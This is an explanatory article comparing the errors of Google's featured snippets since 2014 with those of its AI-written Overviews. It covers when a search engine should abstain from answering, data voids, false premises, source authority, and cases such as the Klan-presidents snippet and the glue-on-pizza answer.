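# Search answer boxes from 2014 and what their errors predicted about AI-written search answers

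## How search engines came to answer questions directly

An answer box is a panel that answers a query on the search results page itself, above or beside the links. The earliest ones handled queries that a number or a line of text could answer, such as sums, weather forecasts and dictionary definitions. From 2012 Google extended them to facts about people and places, then to explanations copied from websites, and eventually to summaries written by a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce new text a word or part of a word at a time.

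Google's knowledge panels show facts from a database of people, places and things. Its featured snippets show a short passage copied from one web page, with a link to that page. Its AI Overviews are answers that a language model writes from several web pages. Google introduced featured snippets in January 2014 and began giving AI Overviews to all its US users in May 2024. In the decade between, some featured snippets became notorious for being wrong, which journalists and researchers documented well. How far did that record predict the errors that AI-written answers later made, and which of those errors were new? What could search companies have learned from it before they launched AI-written answers?

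### From a database of facts to written summaries

Until 2012, search engines mostly matched the words of a query to the words on web pages. In May of that year, Google launched the Knowledge Graph, a database of entities (people, places, organisations, things) and the relations between them. *Introducing the Knowledge Graph*, Google's launch post, explained the change with the query "taj mahal". A word-matching engine treats the query as two words, but a user may mean the monument, a musician or a casino in Atlantic City. At launch, the database held more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts, drawn from public sources such as Wikipedia, the CIA World Factbook and Freebase, a database of facts. Google chose which facts to display based on what people had asked in aggregate, such as books for Charles Dickens and buildings for Frank Lloyd Wright. By 2020, Google put the total at 500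 billion facts about five billion entities.

Google's *About knowledge panels* describes the panels as a "quick snapshot" of a topic, which its systems generate automatically. They suit questions with a short factual answer, such as Google's example, "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" Google licenses data for sports scores, share prices and weather. A table of heights and birth dates is not much use for explaining why something happens or how to do it. Those explanations exist mainly as prose on other people's websites.

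Featured snippets moved that prose onto the results page. An ordinary search result shows the title and link first, then a line or two of description, called the "snippet". Google explained in a 2018 post that a featured snippet puts the description first, and that its systems also generate this description differently to make it easier to read. The post's opening example was the query "Why is the sky blue?" These answers are extractive, meaning that the words come from the source and the search engine only selects them. Google also used them on Google Home, its voice-controlled speaker, which read the passage aloud and named the source page. Listeners could find the link in a phone app.

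In early 2023, Microsoft added a chat mode to its search engine Bing, in which a language model composed the reply from web results. Search services whose answers are written by a language model using retrieved pages are called generative search. Google announced its own version, the Search Generative Experience, in May 2023. According to Search Engine Land, a trade publication, people had to opt in through Google's Search Labs programme until March 2024, when Google began testing the answers on some users who had not opted in. On 14 May 2024, *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) announced the US release under the name AI Overviews. Reid, who ran Google Search, expected the feature to reach hundreds of millions of users that week and more than a billion people by the end of the year.

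AI Overviews had reached more than 100 countries by late October 2024 and over 200 countries and territories by May 2025. In March 2025, Google began testing AI Mode, a separate view in which the model's answer replaces the usual results page and the user can ask follow-up questions. In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over 1 billion. Two months later, he reported that the company had joined the two into a single search experience.

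The count of 2.5 billion AI Overviews users is probably closer to a measure of exposure than of preference, because the overviews appear without the user asking for them. Users cannot turn the feature off and can only apply a "Web" filter after searching, according to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. AI Mode looks smaller when measured by share of searches than by number of users. It accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, Goodwin (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, using data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb. Most people still encounter AI-written search answers through AI Overviews, on the main results page.

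### Why companies wanted direct answers

Phones were the clearest reason search engines began answering questions directly. Google first put its knowledge panels beside the column of links on desktop screens. Phone screens had no room for that, so Google split the panels up and placed the pieces among the results. By 2018 mobile searches outnumbered desktop searches worldwide, and Google argued that the traditional page of ten blue links "doesn't work as well" for people searching on a phone or by voice. Reading several pages to find one fact is slow on a small screen, and a passage at the top of the results spares people from doing so.

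The case for giving a single answer is even stronger with a voice assistant, since nobody wants to hear ten links read out. Elsewhere in the 2018 post, Google wrote that featured snippets "aren't meant as a sole source of information" because the ordinary listings still appear along with them. That is true on a screen, but someone using a voice assistant hears only one passage and the name of one website, and has to pick up a phone to see the other listings.

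Google was interested in voice before it had a speaker. In its 2012 launch post, Google called the Knowledge Graph a first step towards the "Star Trek computer", the ship's computer that crew members in the television series question aloud. On that view, a list of links was always a stopgap, and the perfect search engine would understand the question and return exactly what the user wanted.

Google repeatedly stressed speed in its statements from then on. In the launch post, Reid presented AI Overviews as useful for people who want "a quick answer" and lack the time to piece the information together, and summed up the offer as letting Google do the searching. The post also said AI Overviews would shorten longer tasks. One example, a feature still to come, was a single query for yoga studios in Boston with their introductory offers and the walking time from a particular neighbourhood. Pichai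 told developers in 2026 that Google had learned from 27 years of Search "that latency matters", meaning the wait between a request and its response. A generative system has to choose pages and write its text in the time users are willing to wait.

Google earns most of its search revenue from advertising, so it gains when people search more. Reid reported that people with AI Overviews did search more, and added that ads would keep their slots on the page. In July 2026 Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, again credited the AI features with additional queries, and reported that revenue from Search and related services grew 17% in a year. These are a company's statements about its own product, the second set addressed to investors, and the revenue figure does not separate the effect of AI answers from other changes. But they are good enough evidence of motive. Google believed that direct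 answers brought people back, both in answer boxes and in AI-written answers.

Publishers worried in 2014 that readers who got the answer on Google's page would never visit theirs. Google acknowledged the concern but said that featured snippets had turned out to send traffic to the pages they quoted, and that this was why publishers traded tips on how to be chosen.

### The five steps from query to answer

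On a typical day in 2018, 15% of the queries Google received were ones it had never seen before. No staff could write or check answers to those in advance, so the work has to be automatic, with people coming in mainly to rate samples and handle complaints. Both a snippet system and a generative system have to get through the same five steps:

1. decide whether to answer at all;
2. choose the page or pages to rely on;
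3. produce the text of the answer;
4. display it;
5. correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

"Why is the sky blue?" is a convenient query to follow through them because it is harmless, the science is settled and many pages explain it. The example below is based on Google's published descriptions, not on a log of an actual search.

Deciding to show an answer box for a query is called triggering. Showing only links because no answer is reliable enough is called abstention. Google shows a featured snippet when it thinks people want an answer that a short piece of a website can supply, and when its systems have enough confidence in the particular passage. The question of why the sky is blue easily meets both conditions, because one paragraph can answer it and many good ones exist. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an AI Overview should add something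 to what the user would get from Search anyway, and Google should have high confidence in its quality. The typical case is a question that draws on a range of sources. The sky question is a less obvious candidate, since a good snippet already answers it. An overview would need to cover more, for instance why the sky turns red at sunset.

The snippet system chooses one page from those that Google's ranking has already found, according to how well each one answers the question and how helpful it is. For the question about the sky, that might be a science museum's page or a space agency's page for children, and the answer depends on that choice. An AI Overview draws on several pages. To produce it, Google runs a customised version of its Gemini language model together with its ordinary ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, and it asks for more reliable sources on topics such as health and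 money. AI Mode searches more widely, using a technique Google calls "query fan-out", which issues several related searches at once and combines the results. For the sky question, those might include searches on sunsets and on why the sky is not violet.

Google's descriptions are less clear about whether the system finds pages before or after the model writes. Google's *AI Overviews*, a post from May 2024, says that the feature does not simply generate text from its training data, and that the model's tasks include identifying relevant, high-quality results in Google's index. The 2025 document adds that these results "support the information presented in the overview". That could mean that the model writes from pages it already has, or that it drafts a statement and the system then looks for pages to back it, and Google may well do both.

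The two systems differ most in how they produce the text. The snippet system copies a passage and chooses only where it starts and stops. It might copy three sentences from the museum's page explaining that sunlight contains all the colours, that air molecules scatter blue light more than red, and that blue light therefore reaches the eye from every part of the sky. The generative system writes new sentences and can draw on several pages. It could take the basic explanation from one page and from another the rule that scattering varies inversely with the fourth power of the wavelength, which makes blue light at 450 nanometres scatter about six times as strongly as red light at 700. It might add from a third page that the sky does not look violet partly because human eyes are less sensitive to violet. The finished paragraph can be entirely correct even if none of its sentences appears on any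 of the three pages. A reader can check the copied passage by finding the same words on the museum's page, but checking the generated paragraph requires comparing its meaning with that of several pages.

Featured snippets and AI Overviews differ more than their appearance suggests, since both show a block of text with links at the top of the results. A featured snippet quotes one page and links to it. It can also appear lower down, in the expandable "People also ask" list, or next to information from the Knowledge Graph. An AI Overview links to several pages, and on phones the user can expand it and type a follow-up question, which opens AI Mode and keeps the context of the first search. A child's question about the sky can then become a conversation about the colour of the sky on Mars, with the model writing every reply.

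For both featured snippets and AI Overviews, correction usually starts with a user's report. Each featured snippet has a feedback link for reporting wrong information or breaches of Google's policies. Google removes snippets that break those policies. If a website has many such snippets, Google stops showing any from that site but keeps its pages in the ordinary results. AI Overviews have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and a problem-report form that sends Google the user's most recent query and its results. Google prefers fixes that improve a broad range of similar searches to fixes for single queries.

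Fixing a reported error in a featured snippet is different from fixing one in an AI Overview, though. Suppose an answer reversed the colours and said that air scatters red light most. In a featured snippet, the mistake would normally be on the source page, so Google could choose another page or show no box, and the publisher could fix the sentence. In an AI Overview, someone would first have to find out where the mistake came from. One of the source pages might contain it, or they might all be right and the model might have reversed the colours as it wrote, in which case there would be no publisher to contact.

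## Deciding whether to answer at all

Mistakes in AI Overviews are hard to trace, so it matters a good deal which queries get an overview. When a search engine doesn't show one, the user still has the links and loses only the time it takes to open a page and read it. The harm from a wrong answer can be smaller than that, as with the wrong release year for a film, or far greater, as when someone reads the wrong dose for a medicine and takes it.

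### When an answer is worth the risk

A short calculation shows how confident a system should be before it answers. Call the value of a right answer b, the cost of a wrong one c, and the value of abstention 0. If the answer has a chance p of being right, showing it is worth, on average,

pb − (1 − p)c.

This is positive only when p is greater than c/(b + c). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, c = b and the system should answer whenever p is above 0.5. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, c = 9b and p has to be above 0.9.

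The rule comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to choose, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the classifier should choose only when its probability of being right is above 0.8, which corresponds to c = 4b here. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96, so a search engine only needs to estimate whether the probability is above the threshold.

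The average value of showing an answer depends heavily on the subject:

| Chance of being right | Film trivia (c = b) | Medicine dose (c = 9b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.2b | −3.0b |
| 0.8 | +0.6b | −1.0b |
| 0.95 | +0.9b | +0.5b |

With a single threshold of 0.5, the system would show medical answers that do more harm than good on average. With a single threshold of 0.9, it would withhold trivia answers that are right four times out of five. A threshold of 0.7 would cause both problems, because the system would show the medical answer at 0.8 and withhold the trivia answer at 0.6.

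Separate thresholds also help when a system's estimates of its own accuracy are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study using remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a different threshold for each class. By the same reasoning, a search engine that overestimates the accuracy of its answers to rare queries needs a higher threshold for those queries, even when a wrong answer would do little harm.

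Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) that Google does not publish its thresholds or the list of topics on which it holds back from answering. The rule is therefore a standard for judging Google's decisions, and the software that makes them may work very differently.

### The Romans, Snoopy and the rocks

The rule works only if p is the chance that the box correctly answers the question the user asked. In several cases, Google's systems had good evidence for something slightly different.

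A search for "How did the Romans tell time at night" used to bring up a featured snippet about sundials, which are useless in the dark. Google explained in 2018 that the snippet was really its answer to "How did Romans tell time". Many pages connected the Romans with sundials, so the system had high confidence in that answer. Fewer pages discussed the night, so its confidence was too low to answer the actual question, and it showed the sundial answer when it could have shown none. Google defended such near matches by saying that people often open the source and find what they need. The quoted page did explain that the Romans used water clocks at night, and Google later changed the snippet to say so. Google also considered showing, above each near match, the question it answered. That would have helped people looking at a screen, but someone listening to a Google Home speaker would still have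 heard the answer about sundials.

For the query "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", Google showed a snippet with the accurate date of Lincoln's assassination. The result was misleading because a date placed under that question looks like confirmation that Snoopy did it. Requiring more confidence in the answer would not have helped, since the date is beyond doubt. Comparing the date with other sources, a check that Google introduced in 2022 for the highlighted words in snippets, would not have helped either, because the sources all agree. To catch this kind of error, a system has to check the question's premise as well as the answer.

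"How many rocks should I eat?" is a data void because serious writers have had little reason to address it. One of the few pages to cover it was a satirical article, which a company that makes geological software had republished on its website. In May 2024 an AI Overview answered the question from that page. Google said that the overview "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question", and that practically nobody had searched for this before screenshots of the answer spread. The page matched the query very well, but the system had reason to abstain because a good match is poor evidence of truth when there are almost no other pages to choose from.

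### What Google changed in 2022

Google had worked on both false premises and data voids by 2022, two years before the rocks answer. It announced that year that it had trained its systems to detect false premises, and that the update made featured snippets appear 40% less often in such cases. If that figure is accurate, 60 of every 100 snippets that false premises used to trigger would still have appeared. Google did not say how many such queries it had tested or how it had found them. It also did not say how many sound questions lost a useful snippet because the system wrongly flagged them.

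Accounts of what users would see after the change also differ. Google described the Snoopy query as a case where a featured snippet was not helpful, which implies that the box would disappear. Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM* reported that Google would ignore the part about Snoopy and show what the web agreed on about the rest, which would have left the original fault in place. Google's account is probably right, because it is first-hand and fits the 40% figure, which counts snippets that no longer appear.

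For data voids, Google relied on notices above the results, with the links still available below. It introduced the first notices in 2020, and in 2022 it extended them to searches where its systems lacked confidence in the overall quality of the results. One read "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search" and suggested checking the source or trying other search terms. Such a notice depends on a judgement that there is too little reliable material on the subject, and the same judgement should stop an answer box from appearing.

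The notices were very rare. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran the same 1.4 million queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. They had collected the queries from social media posts urging people to search for something. The low-quality notice appeared on 0.021% of the queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. The researchers trace its disappearance to August 2024 and suspect that Google discontinued it.

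Better results do not explain why the notices disappeared. Between the first and third rounds, the average quality score of the websites Google returned rose only from 0.782 to 0.792, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many queries that had once carried the notice still led to poor sites. For example, "vril lizards droning process" brought up pages supporting a conspiracy theory about parasitic lizards. Robertson and colleagues also trained a model to recognise results that resembled those with notices. Using it, they found 29 to 58 times as many data voids as Google had marked, depending on the model's cut-off. A simpler count based on website quality gave a similar result. Their queries over-represent material that people on social media direct each other to, so data voids are probably less common in everyday searching.

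### Why the weakness returned in 2024

By the time AI Overviews launched, Google had been using the term "data void" publicly for two years and had built detectors for false premises and weak results. In its May 2024 post about the errors, Google pointed to strange queries, some apparently designed to make the feature fail. It had tested the feature with samples of typical queries, on a share of live traffic and through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. Samples of typical queries contain few odd ones, such as questions about eating rocks, but Google had known for years that a large share of each day's queries were new to it, so some were bound to be odd. In the same post, Google listed a shortage of good information among the problems that "occur with other Search features too".

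Google has not said whether it applied the detectors it used for featured snippets to AI Overviews. Its repairs after the launch included better detection of nonsensical queries, so whatever detection it had at launch was not enough.

A snippet system needs a passage to copy, so it has nothing to show when no page contains anything like an answer, but a language model can write a fluent paragraph in reply to almost any string of words. In April 2025 people discovered that they could invent a saying, add the word "meaning" and get an explanation from Google. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) reported that an AI Overview explained "you can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that you cannot trick someone twice. The writer tried other made-up phrases and got equally confident explanations, on a results page that also reported no results for the exact wording.

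Training may make this tendency worse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This sets c to 0 in the decision rule, so the threshold is also 0, and a model that always guesses will outscore one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, which is the c = 9b case above.

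Tests of AI models support part of this argument. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that leading models did not reliably abstain from answering, that larger models did no better, and that questions with false assumptions were among those that models still struggled with. Training models to reason at length improved their answers but made them worse at abstaining. But models differ widely. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 questions with false premises to a small model that runs on users' own devices, and it made up answers to 69.1% of them. Three other small models did so for about 26%, 13% and 7%. Neither study tested AI Overviews, but the spread suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem when they choose or train a model.

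Detecting false premises can also cause errors. Suppose that 1 query in 100 contains a false premise, and that a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of sound questions. Out of 10,000 queries, it would flag 90 with false premises and 495 sound ones. Blocking answers to flagged queries would therefore mostly block answers to sound questions. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) examined systems that list a question's hidden assumptions and check them against retrieved text. Weak checking lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

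Google's attitude to risk also mattered. Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reported that Reid told staff in June 2024 that the company would not hold back AI search features because of "occasional problems", though it would test extensively and respond quickly to errors. That position is defensible if errors are rare and mostly harmless, but less so for medical queries, where users bear nearly all of the harm from a wrong answer.

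In 2022 Google treated a false premise as a reason to withhold a featured snippet. By 2025 it was sometimes showing AI Overviews for such searches, "in an effort to provide helpful context", as it said in its statement about the invented sayings. There is a good argument for this. A correct reply to a false premise can be more useful than a page of links, and a language model can write "Snoopy is a fictional dog and did not kill Lincoln" even if no web page contains that sentence. But the model has to detect the false premise first, and it failed to do so with the badger saying.

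### How far AI Overviews spread after 2024

The best evidence of how Google's triggering of AI Overviews changed comes from *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026). The study used 11,372 English-language queries from nine collections of real queries, including Google searches, Quora questions and Amazon product searches. It ran them in October and November 2024 in the seven countries it identified as having AI Overviews, and again in those countries in late August and early September 2025. In October and November 2025 it added 236 more countries. Because the queries stayed the same, any change in how often an overview appeared had to come from Google, not from people asking different things.

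Overviews became more common in every topic and in all seven original countries. In the United States, the share of queries that received one rose from 42% to 67%. For Covid queries, the share rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. Only 74 queries mentioned Covid or coronavirus, so the 66% is approximate, but the increase is too large to be due to chance. In 2025, only half of the Covid overviews had references, compared with 92% of the others.

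Aral and colleagues attribute the Covid figures to politics. They argue that the White House under President Biden pressed platforms to curb Covid misinformation. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order condemning that policy, and they say AI answers to Covid queries then increased "almost overnight". Their data cannot show how quickly the increase happened, because they took no measurements between November 2024 and late August 2025. It could have come in January or in July, or built up gradually. The order also concerned the government's conduct and did not require Google to do anything.

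Other explanations fit at least as well. Google was showing overviews more often on every topic, and it may have come to regard Covid as an ordinary health topic once the emergency had passed. The measurements support a narrower conclusion, that Google was almost certainly restricting overviews on Covid specifically in late 2024 and had lifted or greatly loosened that restriction a year later. In late 2024, 51% of other health queries produced an overview, compared with 1% of Covid queries in the same countries.

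How often overviews appear depends on the queries in the sample. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US queries in March and April 2026 and found overviews on only 13.7% of them. But only about 8% of their queries were questions, compared with two-thirds in the sample that Aral and colleagues used, and over half were about sport. The rate was 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for everything else. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found overviews on 51.5% of a set of real users' queries, 94.6% of requests for simple explanations and 17.4% of Amazon shopping queries. Any estimate of the total number of wrong answers therefore depends on which queries the researchers choose.

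The higher rate for questions matters because false premises often come as questions. Overviews appeared on 73.4% of the trending queries that began with "why" and 72.6% of those that began with "when", as the Snoopy query did. The rate also differed by topic, at 7.5% for political queries and 26.6% for health queries. The low rate for politics fits Google's stated caution about sensitive subjects, and the health rate suggests that this caution varies by subject.

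Google has sometimes stopped showing AI answers for particular queries. It removed AI Overviews for a few health questions after the *Guardian* newspaper reported misleading ones, according to EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*. Two of the queries asked for the normal range of liver tests, and the overviews had given broad figures without allowing for differences such as age and sex. This is again a near match, because the figures were for people in general and the user presumably had one patient in mind.

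### False-premise tests in 2026

In July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how AI chatbots respond to questions with false premises (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). They used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question asking whether the event had happened and another that assumed it had, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

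Google showed an AI Overview for 27 of the 30 questions, and most of the overviews rejected the false story, including the one about the monastery. Microsoft's Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those failed to reject the false story. This suggests that Bing was poor at picking out the questions it could handle. After NPR shared the failures with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for those queries.

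Across Google, Bing and the smaller search engine DuckDuckGo, the summaries left false stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. The comparison somewhat favours the links, because NPR counted a page of links as a failure only when every relevant result repeated the falsehood. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the responses counted as failures still gave useful context and links. The sample is small, and NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 stories, so the test shows less about premises that nobody has yet examined.

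Less familiar falsehoods do seem to cause more trouble. For *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam collected a week of results in January 2026 on two conspiracy theories. The older one, chemtrails, is the belief dating from the 1990s that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to alter the weather or climate. The newer one is the claim that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, are a plot to monitor and control residents. Overviews generally debunked both, if only briefly, but 12.5% of those on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Google replied that AI Overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query", but a page can match a query closely and still be wrong, as the page about eating rocks was.

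## Choosing which pages to trust

A search engine can judge a page by its relevance, meaning how closely it fits the query, and its authority, meaning how far its publisher deserves trust. Software can estimate authority from signs such as links from reputable sites, but neither measure tests whether the page is true. Danny Sullivan, the founder of Search Engine Land, said in The Outline's 2017 article *Google’s featured snippets are worse than fake news* that "Google can't tell if something is truly a fact or not."

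### How a close match beats a reliable page

Imagine that a system gives each page a score of

(1 − a) × match + a × authority,

where match and authority both run from 0 to 1 and a is the weight on authority. Real ranking systems use far more signals, but the formula is enough to show how a bad page can win. The table applies it to the query "presidents in the Ku Klux Klan", with invented values.

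| Page | Match | Authority | Score at a = 0.3 | Score at a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fringe site's list of "Klan presidents" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Reliable biography of one president | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Historian's page about the rumour | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

When authority has a weight of 0.3, the fringe list ranks above the biography because the list repeats the words of the query, while the biography covers a whole career and mentions the Klan briefly, if at all. The biography ranks higher only when the weight on authority exceeds about 0.46. The historian's page would rank first at either weight.

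Experts seldom bother to refute a claim until many people have heard it, so pages that refute obscure claims are often missing. Google's featured snippets did well in 2017 on famous falsehoods. The Outline found that they gave the right answer on whether vaccines are linked to autism, and that a question about jet fuel and steel beams brought up a *Popular Mechanics* article debunking the conspiracy theory about the 9/11 attacks. Both claims had attracted years of rebuttals, written in the words that people type into a search box. The same system could repeat an obscure conspiracy theory as fact if no one had published a rebuttal.

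Weighting authority heavily for every query would cause other mistakes. A hobbyist's exact instructions for mending an old radio would rank below a general page from a large manufacturer. Even in the Klan example, a weight of 0.6 puts the biography above the fringe list, but the biography doesn't answer the user's question. A box quoting it would be a near match, like the one about sundials. If nobody has written the historian's page, the system should show no box.

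### The conspiracy and joke snippets of 2017

Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, was lecturing on the Ku Klux Klan's revival in the 1920s when a student asked whether President Warren Harding had been a member. Shulman thought it unlikely, since Harding had favoured anti-lynching legislation. A second student looked it up on his phone and announced that, according to a featured snippet, Harding had belonged, along with four other presidents.

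The Outline traced the passage to Trent Online, a Nigerian news site, which had taken the article from a site called iloveblackpeople.net. The article named only two sources, the writer David Barton and KKK.org. According to the museum in Harding's former home, the Klan had invented the story about him, and Harding had denied it. Harry Truman is the least clear case of the five. He did meet Klansmen, but Shulman said that if Truman ever joined, he was not very active and later opposed the organisation. The box showed none of this history.

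The Obama snippet appeared in March 2017, just after President Trump accused Barack Obama of wiretapping him. Sullivan searched to see whether Obama was planning a coup, and Google's box said that he was. Sullivan wrote in Search Engine Land's *Google’s “One True Answer” problem* that an ABC News story debunking the rumour was further down the same page. Google therefore chose the conspiracy theory even though it had a reliable page that addressed the question.

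*Google Home Served Up Conspiracy Theories About Barack Obama* (John, 2017) reported that when the BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones, put the question to a Google Home speaker, it replied that Obama was "planning a Communist coup d'etat at the end of his term". Obama's term had ended in January, so even checking the date would have shown that the answer was out of date.

Another box presented a joke by the comedy group Monty Python as a serious answer. Comic writing often imitates serious explanation, so a joke can closely match a question. A system that compares the text with the query can miss the tone, the absurd content and the comedians' name, any of which could help a human reader recognise the joke.

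In 2014 Google named Obama as king of the United States, based on a Breitbart article. Search Engine Land reported the mistake, and Google then used that report as the source for the same answer, which was still appearing in March 2017. An article about a false statement has to repeat the statement, and a system that extracts one sentence can omit the denial.

Some of the errors were on subjects with plenty of good pages. In 2015 the query "What happened to the dinosaurs?" brought up a fundamentalist Christian page titled "What Really Happened to the Dinosaurs?", which matched the query almost word for word. In 2017 a reporter for The Outline typed "MSG FDA" to find the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on the flavouring monosodium glutamate. Although the query named the agency, Google quoted a site that promoted conspiracy theories about MSG.

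### What Google's diagnosis explained

In its 2018 post, Google accepted that it deserved criticism for the Obama snippet and for another that called women evil. It wrote that it had failed to weigh authority "strongly enough for such rare and fringe queries", which in the formula means that a was too low for them. Google then gave its quality raters, who are paid to assess results, more detailed examples of misleading pages, hoaxes and unsupported conspiracy theories to flag. It said this work helped its systems recognise when the results for a query were prone to poor material, and that it might show no snippet in those cases.

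The diagnosis fits the Klan snippet better than the Obama one, because Sullivan found that Google's top suggestions for people who had typed "Is Obama" included the coup. The question may have been rare until that week, but by then it was somewhat popular. Questions about dinosaurs and food additives weren't on the fringe either.

Giving more weight to authority would also have missed a different kind of error. When users asked whether Trump was paranoid, Google answered that he was mentally ill, using a snippet from an opinion piece in *Slate*. Sullivan judged that *Slate*, a widely respected magazine, would pass any vetting Google might introduce. Authority usually belongs to a publisher, but the same publisher may print reporting, opinion and satire. In 2024, the article about eating rocks had the same advantage as the *Slate* piece, because it appeared on a geology company's website.

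### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 an AI Overview advised using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google attributed this kind of answer to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". The system had presented an anonymous commenter's joke as cooking advice. Featured snippets, launched ten years earlier, had made much the same mistake when one quoted Monty Python.

Authority is especially hard to judge on forums. Google pointed out that forums are often a great source of first-hand information, and an experienced cook may well have posted the best available advice about pizza on one. The joke and the good advice can be on the same site, or even the same page, so a score for the whole site cannot separate them.

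Plenty of people have written seriously about pizza, so a question about it is not a data void, unlike the question about eating rocks. A detector that looks for weak results would have found nothing wrong, since the overview placed the joke among ordinary cooking tips. Comparing the tip with other pages would not have exposed it either, because cookery writers do not warn readers against glue. A cross-check catches a falsehood only if somebody has contradicted it, or if the system treats its absence from every other recipe as a reason for doubt.

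AI Overviews combine pages in a new way, rewriting material from several sources in the same helpful tone. This removes the commenter's username, the sarcasm and the replies from other people, so a sarcastic suggestion to use glue reads exactly like the tip before it. In a featured snippet, users could at least see the name "Trent Online" and suspect that it might be a poor source for American history. Google Home had already removed some of these clues by reading every snippet in the same voice, although it began with "According to" and the name of the source.

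Using several pages can make errors more or less likely, depending on how the system combines them. Suppose that 2% of the pages a system uses contain a joke or a falsehood that it would fail to recognise. A snippet built from one page then has a 2% chance of including one. An overview built from eight pages has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, if the pages are independent and the system takes something from each. But if it keeps only what most of the pages agree on, the chance falls almost to zero. Requiring agreement makes sense for a date or a height, but less so for a list of tips, because the point of using several pages is to collect tips that appear on only some of them.

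Google responded by limiting satire and humour in AI Overviews, and by limiting user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. User-generated content was still common two years later. In the spring 2026 sample, Xu and colleagues found that 14.2% of references in AI Overviews led to social media, video sites and forums, slightly more than one per overview. YouTube was the most cited site, while the forum Reddit accounted for under 1% of references. The combined share for these kinds of site was 10.7% for health and 28.9% for beauty and fashion. This difference could reflect stricter limits on riskier subjects or, more simply, that people discuss make-up on social media more than they discuss medicine.

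### Are the cited pages better than the ordinary results?

Two studies from 2026 had opposite results. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews referred to significantly fewer high-credibility sources and significantly more low-credibility sources than traditional search results did. Xu and colleagues found the reverse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, and the sites on the first page of results beside them averaged 0.611.

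The scale combines several sets of ratings of news sites by experts and members of the public. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The lead of 0.12 is a little smaller than the gap between Reuters and the *New York Times*.

Much of that lead arises because the overviews cite less social media. In the study by Xu and colleagues, half of the first-page links went to social platforms, video sites and forums, compared with about one in seven of the overviews' references. The first pages also had roughly 32 links each, and few users look at them all. The first link alone scored 0.777 for credibility, compared with 0.740 for the overviews' sources. Over the first five links the two were almost level. The overviews led by 0.034 over the first ten and by 0.110 over the whole page. Someone who reads the top few results would not, on average, find better sources in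 the overview.

The studies differed in almost every part of their design:

| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 11,372, mostly from older research collections | 55,393 searches of trending queries |
| Dates | October 2024 to November 2025 | March and April 2026 |
| Places | Up to 243 countries | United States |
| Credibility measure | High, or medium and low combined | Score from 0 to 1 |
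| Overview sources with a rating | 18.7% | 60.4% |
| Ordinary results with a rating | 20.8% | 48.6% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the credibility measure as an explanation. Aral and colleagues used categories from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sources, and counted medium-credibility sites as low. An overview that cited a medium-credibility news site therefore counted the same as one that cited a site promoting pseudoscience. The result Aral and colleagues found may largely reflect a shift from high-credibility sources to medium-credibility ones.

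But the measure cannot fully explain the result. When Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual accuracy, the overviews' sources still scored higher. They also scored slightly higher on a second set of ratings. A third measure, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, showed no significant difference.

Each repeat analysis covered only the sites that appeared in both sets of ratings. On the original 0-to-1 score, the overviews led by 0.133 among sites that Media Bias/Fact Check also rated, but by just 0.008 and 0.005 among sites shared with the other two sets. Only the list of sites differed between these comparisons, so the result depends heavily on which sites have ratings. Aral and colleagues had ratings for only about a fifth of the sources on each side, and the rest could be better or worse.

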